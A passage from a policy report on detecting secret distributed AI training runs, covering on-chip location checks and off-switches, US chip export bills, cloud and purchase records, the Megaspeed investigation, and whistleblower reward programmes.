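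| Separate guarantee processor | One processor in a sealed enclosure monitors all instructions and data entering and leaving the chip | Easier to protect physically | A single point of failure, with an unknown effect on speed |
| Existing performance counters | New logic sets limits on operations that the H100 already counts | Cheapest, because most of the hardware exists | Makers designed the counters for debugging, not to resist tampering |

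The off-switches would take up little space. Petrie's design uses fewer than 40,000 transistors per block, so 10,000 blocks would need fewer than 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. But nobody has a working prototype of a full on-chip metering system. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that it would take another four years to spread widely. On that estimate, if they began in December 2026, the system would be in wide use by mid-2032 at the earliest.

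The system would not cover most chips already in use. Rahman notes that nobody can add these mechanisms to a chip that lacks the necessary firmware, and an evader is unlikely to install a voluntary update on one that has it. Older chips would become more attractive to evaders as controls on new ones tightened. This is another reason to register existing chips without waiting for better hardware.

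### The Chip Security Act and Fleet Intelligence

In the United States, the main proposal for location checks is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says the original bill would require advanced AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export. These might include regular location checks through a server, export certificates or software that authenticates the chip. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says the bill doesn't prescribe a single technology and that data centres without an internet connection could use on-site audits.

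The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), which draws on a report in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* gives 26 March as the date it was cleared for a vote by the full House. On 4 December, Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that Senator Tim Scott had agreed the day before to include it in the final defence bill. He was the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, according to the report, and the sources said the text had changed little. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

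According to Eastland, the measure would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. An exporter might comply by keeping better stock records, without any timing checks. The measure is meant to keep chips out of countries such as China, so it would do little about an evader who buys and uses chips inside the United States. It could still produce servers, standards and experience that a later law on training could use.

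On 30 November, before Congress acted, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI computing would have to install Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying the identity and location of chips. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* reports that Nvidia will use the software during BIS inspections and carry out physical checks after delivery. The company hasn't disclosed any penalty for customers who refuse.

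Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. If each were equal to one H100, they would make up about 0.6% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites an estimate that the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, about 69 times the number covered. Even Epoch AI's low estimate of the chips smuggled into China, 290,000 H100-equivalents, is probably larger than the monitored fleet.

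The new requirement will increase coverage, but only among customers that Nvidia knows and can refuse to supply. It doesn't apply to private companies with their own small clusters, the owners most like Rahman's evader. A location check also can't show who is renting a chip remotely. The Commerce Department addressed that problem separately with a cap on renting to Chinese firms, as ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* explains.

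### Could a location check become a back door?

Nvidia has campaigned against putting back doors (built-in ways for an outsider to get into a system) in chips, and an industry group it belongs to called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, according to Eastland. Nvidia's decision to make Fleet Intelligence mandatory weakens the claim that tracking may be infeasible, although software for willing customers is easier to build than a check that resists a hostile owner.

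Critics of the bill compare it with the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device from the 1990s that let law enforcement read users' messages. Security experts objected that this access would weaken everyone's encryption. The CAIS Action Fund replies that a location check contains no decryption key, and that the data would stay with companies, which would notify the authorities only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

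Brass and Aarne stress that location verification lets owners prove roughly where their chips are and doesn't allow invasive monitoring. This is convincing for a simple timing check, because the chip only proves its identity and the server only measures the delay, and neither step requires access to the owner's data. Badly written firmware could still create a security flaw, which is a good reason to publish the code and let outsiders test it.

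The objection is much stronger against offline licensing. Whoever controls the licences can stop the chips, whether a government in a trade dispute or a thief who has stolen the signing key. A hospital or a foreign ministry would have reason to worry about this even if it trusted the current authority. Automatic renewal for owners in good standing would make accidental shutdowns less likely, but it wouldn't remove the power to shut chips down deliberately.

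China has already raised this concern. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any. Beijing would probably not accept licences that Washington could refuse to renew. A treaty could require both governments to approve any shutdown, but then either could block the shutdown of chips it wanted to protect.

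Foreign customers might also turn to other suppliers if they distrusted American chips, though they have few alternatives for now. Feith cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1–2% as much advanced AI computing power as the United States in 2026. The United States can therefore probably require location checks without losing many sales. A remote shutdown mechanism, however, would give other countries a much stronger reason to build their own chips.

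## Following purchases, payments and cloud accounts

Forensic accounting uses purchases, payments, invoices and company records to reconstruct undeclared activity. Few AI chips in use today report their own location, but somebody bought each of them, and whoever runs them has to pay for premises, electricity and staff. The method works on chips of any age, and it can connect sites that look unrelated by tracing their payments to the owner who ultimately funds them all.

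Rahman considers financial investigation very well suited to finding distributed training, and calls large purchases of AI hardware by private buyers in market economies "easily detectable", but cites no evidence for this. The best test of this claim so far is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that bought billions of dollars of Nvidia hardware and has since been investigated in several countries.

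### From an invoice to an audit

An investigation would go roughly like this:

1. Investigators collect sellers' invoices and customs records to find out who has bought AI chips and servers.
2. They match each purchase to a site that the buyer has declared. A buyer with 200 chips and room for 50 has to explain where the others are.
3. If the buyer is a reseller or a company with no real business, they follow payments and share registers to the people behind it.
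4. They compare the hardware with rent, electricity bills and payroll. Bills that are much too high for a company's declared business may point to undeclared chips. Bills that are too low suggest that declared chips have gone elsewhere.
5. They audit the most suspicious buyers, who must produce the chips or prove what happened to them.

Electricity records are more useful to an accountant than to a grid operator. If each chip draws about 1.2 kilowatts including cooling, a 16-chip node uses as much power as about 15 households. No electricity company would find that odd, but an accountant might wonder why a two-person consultancy was paying for it. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose both their chip imports and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Officials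 could then compare the two.

Finding the real buyer is harder. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* explains that Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through distributors, server makers and cloud companies, so its records may list only a middleman. The chips may also be a small part of a deal. C4ADS found that sellers had bundled the restricted chips bought by Chinese universities into multimillion-dollar contracts.

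Customs records can expose small shipments. C4ADS identified 50 shipments that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one server. But an evader who buys and uses chips within one country leaves no customs record.

Front companies are another obstacle. In court records described by Fortune (2026), a New York marketing executive is accused of seeking partners who could find Chinese buyers or customers willing to act as a front. His business partner allegedly told him to delete every mention of China. Such messages are strong evidence, but investigators usually get them only after they suspect someone.

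### What the Bank Secrecy Act offers as a model

American banks have decades of experience with customers who split transactions to avoid attention. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, the main US law against money laundering, regulators require banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. A bank must add up a customer's cash transactions from the same day if it knows about them, and it must also report suspicious transactions below that amount.

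Splitting a deposit to avoid a report is called structuring, and Congress made it a crime in 1986. Prosecutors have to show that the depositor meant to avoid the report, but they don't have to prove that the money came from crime. A similar law for chips could require sellers to report sales above a certain size and forbid buyers to split purchases to stay below it. Prosecutors could then convict an evader without proving that 34 separate sites had trained the same model.

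The reporting duty would have to fall on sellers. Companies usually pay for servers by bank transfer, which the cash rule doesn't cover, and the bank can't tell whether a payment to an electronics distributor was for AI chips or office laptops. The reporting threshold would also have to be low, because each site in Rahman's 34-node network contains only about $900,000 of hardware.

A low limit catches innocent people. In 2017, a US Treasury inspector general found that the money was legally earned in about 90% of the structuring cases it sampled. A university that buys eight chips a year because its grants allow no more could look much like an evader. Any law against splitting chip purchases would need a strict test of intent to protect such buyers.

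### Splitting a run across cloud accounts

An evader can also rent chips, in which case the cloud company keeps the records. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) examines compute structuring in the cloud, where a developer splits a training run among several accounts or companies. The parts may run one after another, each picking up the partly trained model from the last, or at the same time, exchanging updates. A developer might also disguise training as another workload, such as a weather simulation.

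Cloud companies already record much of what a regulator would need. They know what hardware each customer ordered and for how long, how fast its machines are connected, how much data goes in and out, and how much energy the job uses. Some also record how busy the chips are. They don't collect customers' code or training data. Seferis and Fist propose using the records as follows:

1. The cloud company compares each job with limits on total operations, operations per second and the speed of the links between machines. A job above all three counts as training, and one above any of them as possible training.
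2. For each customer, it adds up the possible training jobs that ran one after another.
3. It also adds up jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data.
4. If the total exceeds the legal threshold, or the combined speed would be enough to train a frontier model in a reasonable time, inspectors look more closely.

For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest examining every job above 10^24, so that an evader would have to split the run into more than 100 parts to avoid notice. They would set the speed limit so that training a frontier model below it would take at least three or four years. Completing 10^26 FLOP in three years requires about 10^18 operations per second, the maximum 16-bit speed of about 1,070 H100s. Disguising a job doesn't help the evader much, because fake activity can only add to these measurements and can't reduce the operations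 that training requires.

The argument assumes that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training, that these companies know who their customers are and share their records, and that developers want to finish within about 18 months. Seferis and Fist argue for the method but report no tests of it. Testing it would be difficult at present because, as they point out, the public datasets of cloud jobs don't represent frontier training.

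The method is least convincing against distributed training. Seferis and Fist relied on experiments with models of up to a billion parameters, in which sites exchanged about 500 times less data than usual. They argued that a frontier run would still be noticeable if its sites exchanged 1,000 times less data. The Covenant-72B run has since trained a far larger model with about 4,400 times less. Seferis and Fist accept that their method would fail if the parts of a run hardly needed to communicate, and training methods are moving in that direction.

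The limits would also have to be lower for smaller runs. Each site in the 34-node network performs about 8×10^23 operations in two years, so a limit of 10^24 would miss it unless the site was flagged for the speed of its internal links. Keeping the same ratio to the EU's threshold of 10^25 would lower the limit to 10^23. That would catch every site, but also any customer who kept a server with eight H100s busy for six months at 40% of its maximum 8-bit speed. Seferis and Fist consider false alarms a minor burden because so few companies can afford frontier training, but a limit of 10^23 could flag the many companies that can afford one server.

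An evader who owns the chips leaves no record of the work with a cloud company. Rahman's simulated evader buys its hardware, so sales records matter far more than cloud records in that case.

### Why cloud companies would have to share records

A developer could rent a tenth of the chips it needs from each of ten cloud companies. Each company would see an ordinary contract, and only someone with all ten sets of records could calculate the total. Seferis and Fist therefore want cloud companies to report large jobs to one another or to a central regulator. They expect the main difficulty to be political, because the United States, the EU and China would have to agree on a common procedure.

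One proposal is to protect privacy by replacing customers' legal names with identifiers. This would work for an honest customer who used the same identity everywhere. But a customer with ten shell companies would have ten identifiers, so the regulator would still have to keep information on who owned each company. It could limit the intrusion by opening that information only when the combined records looked suspicious.

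Trade secrets are harder to protect. The size and dates of a job can reveal when a developer is training its next model and how much it is spending. Some of the largest cloud companies also sell AI models, so customers could reasonably object to cloud companies sharing these records with each other. Reporting only to a regulator would keep the information from competitors, but it would create a database that foreign spies would want to steal. Nobody appears to have estimated the cost of these risks.

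### Know-your-customer rules and remote access

Know-your-customer rules require a business to check who its customers are and, in stricter versions, who owns them. According to Seferis and Fist, cloud companies already record names, billing addresses, card details and internet addresses. These records identify the account holder but not necessarily the person in charge. A January 2026 BIS rule, published in the Federal Register, went further for certain chips sold to China by making licences conditional on the recipient's checks against unauthorised remote use.

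BIS extended this approach to data centres worldwide in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, an interim final rule released on 16 November 2026. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) gives the date as 19 November. The rule adds section 744.24 to the US export regulations, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company that is based in China, Macau or another restricted country, or whose ultimate parent is based there.

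"Knowledge" of a prohibited use includes awareness that one is highly probable, so suppliers can't protect themselves by not asking. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that BIS will presume a supplier knew of a prohibited use if a data centre withholds information about its customers. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

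Two features of the BIS rule would be useful in a law on illicit training. The rule adds up the computing power a customer uses across linked data centres, including sites connected only digitally. This is close to an owner-wide total, which a cluster threshold does not include. The rule also covers customers who train models on behalf of a restricted company, so an evader gains less by renting through an intermediary.

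The limit is high, at 12 million in "total processing performance", which BIS calculates by multiplying a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to about 758 H100s. The 544 GH200s in the 34-node network would score only 8.6 million, so a Chinese company could rent that many without anyone needing a licence under this rule. In a single data centre, 758 H100s running at 40% of their maximum 8-bit speed would pass 10^25 FLOP in just over six months.

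The rule applies only to customers from restricted countries, so it wouldn't affect an American company that trained in breach of American law. Its legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that its regulations didn't cover the service of providing computing capacity, and that the agency had asked Congress for new powers to control it.

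### Megaspeed

Megaspeed began as the overseas arm of a Chinese video game company. It took its present name in March 2023, when all its shares went to a company in the British Virgin Islands. By November, the shares belonged to an entity owned by a Singaporean businessman. The Los Angeles Times' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026) reports that Megaspeed's total assets grew roughly 90-fold in a year, to almost $3 billion at the end of 2024. Changes of ownership and very fast growth in a new company are signs a financial investigator would hope to notice.

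Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to C4ADS, which cites Bloomberg and *The New York Times*. Drawing on company records, C4ADS adds that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. Crypto News Navigator, a news aggregator, puts the total at 136,000 chips and says that Megaspeed rented capacity to the Chinese company Alibaba. Such rentals were generally legal at the time, so neither the purchases nor the Chinese customers proved an offence.

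Investigators had to establish whether the chips were still in Megaspeed's data centres, and the counts don't agree. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Bloomberg's finding that Nvidia's tally of the chips Megaspeed had bought through its hardware partners was 50,000 too low, more than a third of the 136,000. Nvidia said in November 2025 that its inventory checks had found everything in place. A month later it said it had checked more warehouses that held the missing hardware, but gave no number. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia claimed to have visited told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware.

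The date the sales ended is also disputed. Nvidia says it stopped all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, but Malaysian trade records show Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips that November, worth about $787 million. Megaspeed denies any illicit transfers and says it has cooperated with US inspections. It has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

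The premises also raised suspicions. A letter from Senator Cotton's office summarises press reports of near-empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore, and chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre. According to UDN's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國？*, US officials saw those boxes in September 2024 and suspected that the chips might be going to China, but had no firm proof.

Journalists used a loan filing to find restricted chips in China. Engadget's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* describes how Bloomberg found a Chinese company's filing that offered a rack of 72 restricted Nvidia chips as security for a loan of about $14 million. A public warranty database linked the rack's serial number to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer. Hospodářské noviny's *Tchajwanci vystopovali čipy od Nvidie v datovém centru v Šanghaji* reports that Gigabyte then traced the hardware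 to shipments it had sent to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025. The borrower had worked for Megaspeed, but Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed sent the rack to China.

Singapore opened its own investigation in February 2025. It questioned Megaspeed's former chief executive and withheld her passport, but found insufficient evidence that she had committed a crime. In November 2026, the United States put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist because of the risk of diversion. The Justice Department was still investigating.

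More than two years passed between the officials' visit and the blacklisting. An evader who began a 740-day training run on the day of the visit would have finished about a month before the United States acted.

### How visible is a $31 million purchase?

Rahman's claim that investigators would easily detect such purchases immediately follows examples costing $441 million and several billion dollars. The claim is much more plausible for those examples than for the 34-node network. The table compares the networks' hardware costs with some known or alleged purchases.

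| Purchase | Value | Share of Megaspeed's reported $4.6 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One site in the 34-node network | $0.9 million | 0.02% |
| The whole 34-node network (10^25 FLOP) | $31 million | 0.7% |
| 2,400 H100s ordered for a Chinese appliance company | $120 million | 2.6% |
| Megaspeed's GB300 imports in November 2025 | $787 million | 17% |
| The 4,706-node network (10^26 FLOP) | $3.8 billion | 83% |

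Megaspeed's purchases of about $2 billion in a single year made up nearly 2% of Nvidia's worldwide data-centre sales, according to the figures in UDN and the letter from Senator Cotton's office. By the same ratio, the $3.8 billion spent on the 4,706-node network would account for almost 4% of a year's sales. The seller could hardly overlook a customer that large, but it would also have a commercial reason not to ask too many questions.

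The 34-node network would account for about 0.03%. Its 544 chips could be bought in two or three orders of the size one dealer in China described as typical. An investigator who already suspected the buyer could probably connect the purchases, but someone looking through all sales for anything unusual would have little reason to pick them out, especially if each site belonged to a different company.

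Even for the largest purchases, only the purchase itself is "easily detectable". Officials had noticed Megaspeed by September 2024, but two years later they still hadn't established in public where all its chips were. Showing what the chips had computed would have been even harder.

### What financial surveillance has achieved

Anti-money-laundering rules have a poor record by the most common measure, the share of criminal money that authorities seize. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized and froze less than 1% of the criminal money flowing through the financial system, probably about 0.2%. Ronald Pol, a researcher on financial crime, calculated in 2020 that authorities recovered about 0.1% of criminal proceeds and that businesses spent more than 100 times that amount on compliance.

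These figures are rightly disputed. Nobody knows how much criminal money exists, so the denominator is largely a guess, and recovering money is only one purpose of the rules. In a 2020 report, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that more than 72% of the investigators it surveyed at six federal agencies had used Bank Secrecy Act reports. In 2018, the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, found that a median of only 4% of banks' suspicious activity reports led to follow-up inquiries from law enforcement. But investigators can search the reports without contacting the bank, so that figure probably understates their use.

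Estimates of the cost vary just as much. The GAO looked at 11 American banks and found that compliance with the Act made up about 2% of operating expenses at the three smallest and less than 1% at the three largest. That burden is real, but much smaller than Pol's comparison suggests. Reporting rules for AI chips would probably also burden small sellers most, because they have fewer sales over which to spread the cost of a compliance officer.

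Chips should be easier to follow than money because one company makes most of them, they need electricity, and nobody can send them abroad in a few seconds. The detection rates that Epoch AI used in its smuggling estimate, roughly a quarter for tax evasion and a third for corporate fraud, are therefore probably a better guide than the recovery rate for criminal money. A one-in-four chance of detection might deter a company with a lot to lose, but it would be a weak safeguard against a group prepared to take the risk.

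### When the evader controls the banks

Financial investigators depend on banks, sellers and company registries for records. A government that trains AI in secret can forbid its banks to share them. It can also pay for the hardware from a classified budget and let a ministry or state-owned company hold it. Foreign investigators are then limited to records held outside the country.

Those records can still be useful because suppliers and customs offices abroad keep their own files, and payments in dollars usually pass through American banks. But sanctions on Russia show the limits of such records. Even a large coalition with access to the dollar system had not cut off Russia's imports of goods used on the battlefield. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that these imports were only about 10% lower in value in the first ten months of 2023 than before the sanctions. The quantity may have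 fallen further, since Russia often had to pay higher prices through intermediaries.

The Shanghai trace succeeded partly because Chinese companies had described their servers in filings that journalists could read. The Chinese government could close such filings to outsiders, although it couldn't erase Gigabyte's shipping records. If it used chips from its own factories, investigators would have no foreign seller to ask. Rahman recognises that no single conventional intelligence method would defeat a determined state.

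## Getting insiders to report

Payment records can show that somebody bought AI chips, but the people who installed the chips may know what they are for. A whistleblower is someone, usually an insider, who reports wrongdoing to someone who might stop it. Rahman considers whistleblower programmes well suited to distributed training because an evader with many sites needs many buyers, installers and technicians, any of whom might talk. By contrast, a small team could run a single secure facility. The programmes also need no new hardware, so they would work for chips already in use.

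MIRI makes the same argument more strongly. It expects an evader to need tens of thousands of nodes, each visited by technicians, and concludes that nobody could guarantee that all the technicians would stay silent. But the networks in Rahman's own simulation have between 2 and 4,706 nodes, and the one that reaches the EU's threshold has only 34.

### The chance that somebody talks

Suppose that n insiders know about an illegal run, and that each has a probability p of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one report is therefore:

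1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 100 insiders independently has a 1% chance of reporting in a given year, the chance that at least one reports is 63% within a year and 87% over the 740 days of a simulated run.

Nobody has published staffing figures for a secret training network, so the table assumes five organisers who know everything about the network and, for every two sites, one technician who knows about it.

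| Simulated run (FLOP) | Sites | Knowing insiders | Chance of a report in 740 days if p = 1% | Chance if p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | 6 | 12% | 1% |
| 10^25 | 34 | 22 | 36% | 4% |
| 2.1×10^25 (GPT-4) | 101 | 56 | 68% | 11% |
| 3.8×10^25 (Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 | 318 | Over 99% | 48% |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | 2,358 | Over 99% | 99% |

The largest network would be hard to keep secret even if each insider were very unlikely to talk. The 34-node network has a reasonable chance of staying hidden, but if a memory limit forced its developer to use five times as many sites, the number of insiders would rise to 90 and, with p at 1%, the chance of a report would rise to 84%.

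### Where the formula is too optimistic

The formula treats insiders as independent, but people who work together tend to act alike because they share an employer, beliefs and fears. Suppose that in nine networks out of ten everyone is completely loyal, while in the tenth each of 100 insiders has a 10% chance of reporting. The average is still 1% per person, but the chance of at least one report falls from 63% to about 10%. A second year doesn't raise that chance much, because the loyal networks stay loyal.

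Many workers may also not know that they are helping with anything illegal. A technician can replace a faulty server without knowing what it computes. If only the five organisers know and p is 1%, the chance of a report within 740 days is about 10%, whether the network has 34 sites or 4,706.

A chip registry would help insiders report illegal training. Few technicians could recognise an illegal training run, but many could check whether a chip's identifier was on an official list. If possessing an unlisted chip were an offence, they could report the chip without knowing anything about the model.

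The size of the workforce is uncertain too. The 34-node network would lose a chip about every four days, which one or two travelling technicians could probably handle. At the same failure rate, the 4,706-node network would lose about 36 chips a day and need dozens of technicians. Automation will mean fewer engineers are needed to supervise a run, but people will still have to install and repair the machines.

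Finally, a report is useful only if somebody believes it and acts on it. If officials followed up half of all reports, chosen roughly at random, 100 insiders with a p of 1% would produce a useful report in 39% of years instead of 63%. If officials distrusted every report about a particular network, having more insiders would make no difference.

### Thirty people who did report

The most detailed evidence on how insiders behave comes from *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026). Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. They spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic work. Many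 of their results are ranges. The lower figure counts only documented cases, and the upper figure adds every case in which the facts are unclear.

At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, and at least a third also had a grudge. Money played a part in 27% of cases, although only four people reported through a legal process that could have paid them. Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case to avoid relying on what whistleblowers said about themselves. They also cite a study of 26 people who reported fraud by drug companies. Those people could receive 15–25% of the money recovered, yet their three most common motives were integrity, justice and altruism.

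The main deterrents were fear of retaliation (43–83%), social pressure (47–77%) and doubt that anyone would act on the report (40–83%). The fear of retaliation was well founded, since between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered it, most often as harassment or dismissal, and four received death threats. Reporting harmed the careers of about half, although between 17% and 30% ended up better off.

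Half of them first reported to someone inside their own organisation, but at least 83% had gone to an outsider by their final report. In an illicit training run, a manager who received the first report would probably be part of the scheme and would have time to move the chips. Insiders would therefore need to know about an outside office before they had anything to report. Beri and Baker recommend publicity and compulsory training for staff in the industry. For distributed AI training, the audience should include electricians and server installers as well as AI researchers.

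At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it. However, in the 19 cases of continuing wrongdoing with a known end date, the wrongdoing typically lasted about three years in total, which is longer than a 740-day training run. In a quarter of these cases, it lasted at least eight years.

The study gives less support to the idea that every technician is a potential whistleblower. At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, but about 80% of those insiders were executives or mid-level employees, and nearly all understood the general nature of the wrongdoing. Most worked for organisations with more than 10,000 staff, where the people who notice a problem may have little to do with those who caused it. In a private network of 20 people, by contrast, almost everyone who understands the project has chosen to join it.

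All 30 people reported, and their reports became famous, so the sample can't be used to estimate the share of insiders who report (p in the formula). The moral motives are also hard to interpret, because colleagues who stayed silent may have had the same scruples. Beri and Baker recognise this problem and looked for information about silent colleagues, but found too little to publish. They note that some of their results, including the move from internal to external reporting, match those of broader studies. Only four of the 30 sought anonymity, but this figure probably doesn't generalise, because anonymous whistleblowers are much less likely to become famous.

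### Do rewards work?

Beri and Baker's first recommendation is to pay whistleblowers a share of the penalty, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has done under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The SEC's programme pays 10–30% of the money collected to people whose information leads to a successful case, and it recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. In the 2024 fiscal year, the SEC received about 24,980 tips and made awards to 47 people.

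Large recoveries don't prove that rewards produced the tips, since some people would have reported anyway. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) tested this in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, a study of alleged fraud at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in healthcare, where the False Claims Act often entitles them to a share of the money the government recovers, but only 14% in other industries. Healthcare also differs in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

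There is also some evidence that rewards prevent fraud. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, estimated that the SEC programme reduced accounting fraud by 12–22% at companies newly exposed to such rewards, which is worthwhile but leaves most of the fraud in place.

Experiments also show that rewards make people more likely to report, according to a literature review cited by Beri and Baker, but the evidence conflicts on whether money weakens moral motives. Beri and Baker think the benefits of rewards outweigh the drawbacks. That seems right for AI, since a technician with no strong views may need the money as a reason to report, and a scrupulous engineer can refuse it.

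The reward depends on the size of the penalty. Rahman notes that California's SB 53 sets penalties of up to $1 million. The law offers no reward, but 30% of that maximum would be $300,000. This might attract a technician but probably not a leading researcher, given that OpenAI's chief executive has claimed that Meta offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Beri and Baker therefore suggest a higher percentage than the SEC's unless the penalties are very large. The reward must remain smaller than the penalty, or a developer and an employee could break the law together, report it and split the profit.

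Percentage rewards may also fail against a private network that has spent all its money on chips. If the network can't pay its fine, a whistleblower promised 30% of that fine gets nothing. A regulator could instead guarantee a minimum reward, paid from public funds or from the sale of the seized chips. The 34-node network's chips cost $15.2 million new, so selling them at even half that price would raise $7.6 million, more than enough for a $1 million reward.

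### Protecting people who come forward

Anonymity makes retaliation harder because an employer has to know whom to punish. Beri and Baker propose letting people report through a lawyer or an anonymous website, and requiring strong cybersecurity at the office that receives the reports. A lawyer can also pass questions back to the whistleblower, which matters when the first report is vague. But anonymity offers little protection in a small group. If only six people know about a run, a detailed report can identify its source. Two of the four people in the study who sought anonymity later lost it.

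Whistleblowers therefore also need protection once people know who they are. Beri and Baker recommend a ban on retaliation like the one in the Dodd-Frank Act, and witness protection for anyone who faces violence. For whistleblowers outside the United States, they suggest S visas, which the US government can give to foreigners who help with criminal investigations.

Their ten recommendations don't include immunity from prosecution, which could be the most important protection here. Between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers they studied had taken part in the wrongdoing. Nearly everyone who knowingly works on an illegal training run would have taken part, and few would report it if that meant going to prison. According to MIRI, the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose offers incentives and a safe harbour to researchers who report secret operations.

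A regulator could copy a policy from competition law. The US Justice Department gives immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess, while the others can still face charges, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. Insiders in a training network tend to act alike, and a similar policy would turn this to the regulator's advantage, because one nervous insider could lead the others to rush to confess. Immunity would be harder to justify for organisers than for technicians, since it might let the person most responsible escape punishment. A regulator could offer organisers a shorter sentence instead.

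### Sorting true reports from false ones

Rewards attract bad tips as well as good ones. The SEC's annual report for 2024 attributes more than 14,000 of that year's tips to two people. Beri and Baker cite criticism that the SEC has only 30 to 50 staff to handle tens of thousands of tips a year, or at least several hundred per employee.

They argue that the number of false reports matters less than how often those reports lead to a fine. If a guilty developer has a probability a of paying a fine F, and an innocent one has a probability b, obeying the law saves a developer (a − b) × F on average. Even many false reports do not weaken deterrence if officials correctly reject them, because b stays near zero. Reviewing them still takes staff time, and true reports may wait in the queue while a training run continues.

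An AI office could check many reports with little effort. A useful report would identify a building, which officials could check against the chip registry, sales records and electricity bills before deciding whether to inspect. They could also penalise people who knowingly made false accusations, for example to disrupt a competitor. Honest mistakes should carry no penalty, because outsiders will struggle to distinguish a secret training run from a lawful cluster. Beri and Baker propose an advice service to help people decide whether they have reasonable grounds to report.

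A specialist AI office would understand insiders' reports best, but they may have more trust in a body that has already protected whistleblowers. If the evader is a government, insiders need somewhere to report besides its own agencies. Under an international agreement, they would need to be able to report directly to the treaty's technical body or to another member.

### The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act

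The United States may soon have a programme of this kind for chip smuggling. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, introduced by the Republican senator Mike Rounds and the Democrat Mark Warner, would create one at BIS. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* lists its main terms:

- BIS must open a secure website for reports within 120 days of the Act becoming law.
- If BIS finds a report credible, it must begin a formal investigation within 60 days.
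- The whistleblower receives an update every 30 days while the investigation continues.
- People whose original information leads to a successful case receive 10–30% of the fines collected.
- Fines for export violations pay for the programme through a new fund.
- Employers may not dismiss, harass or discriminate against employees who lawfully report violations.

Federal employees can't claim a reward for doing their jobs, and people linked to terrorism or on sanctions lists can't claim one either. Foreign citizens are eligible, according to the office of Representative Kean, the bill's sponsor in the House. This matters because a warehouse worker in Malaysia may know more about a smuggled shipment than anyone in the United States.

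The rewards could be large. US export law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction. If an evader smuggled all of the 34-node network's hardware, worth $31 million, the fine could reach $62 million and the reward about $19 million, provided the government could collect the money.

The deadlines address insiders' fear that nobody will act on a report. BIS has few enforcement staff and would need more to meet them, since even a tenth as many tips as the SEC receives would be about 2,500 a year.

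The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 1 on 22 April 2026 (committee record, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The Senate passed its own version without objection on 20 May (NTD, *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling*). In June, Kean drafted the programme as an amendment, apparently to the annual defence bill (House Rules Committee, 2026).

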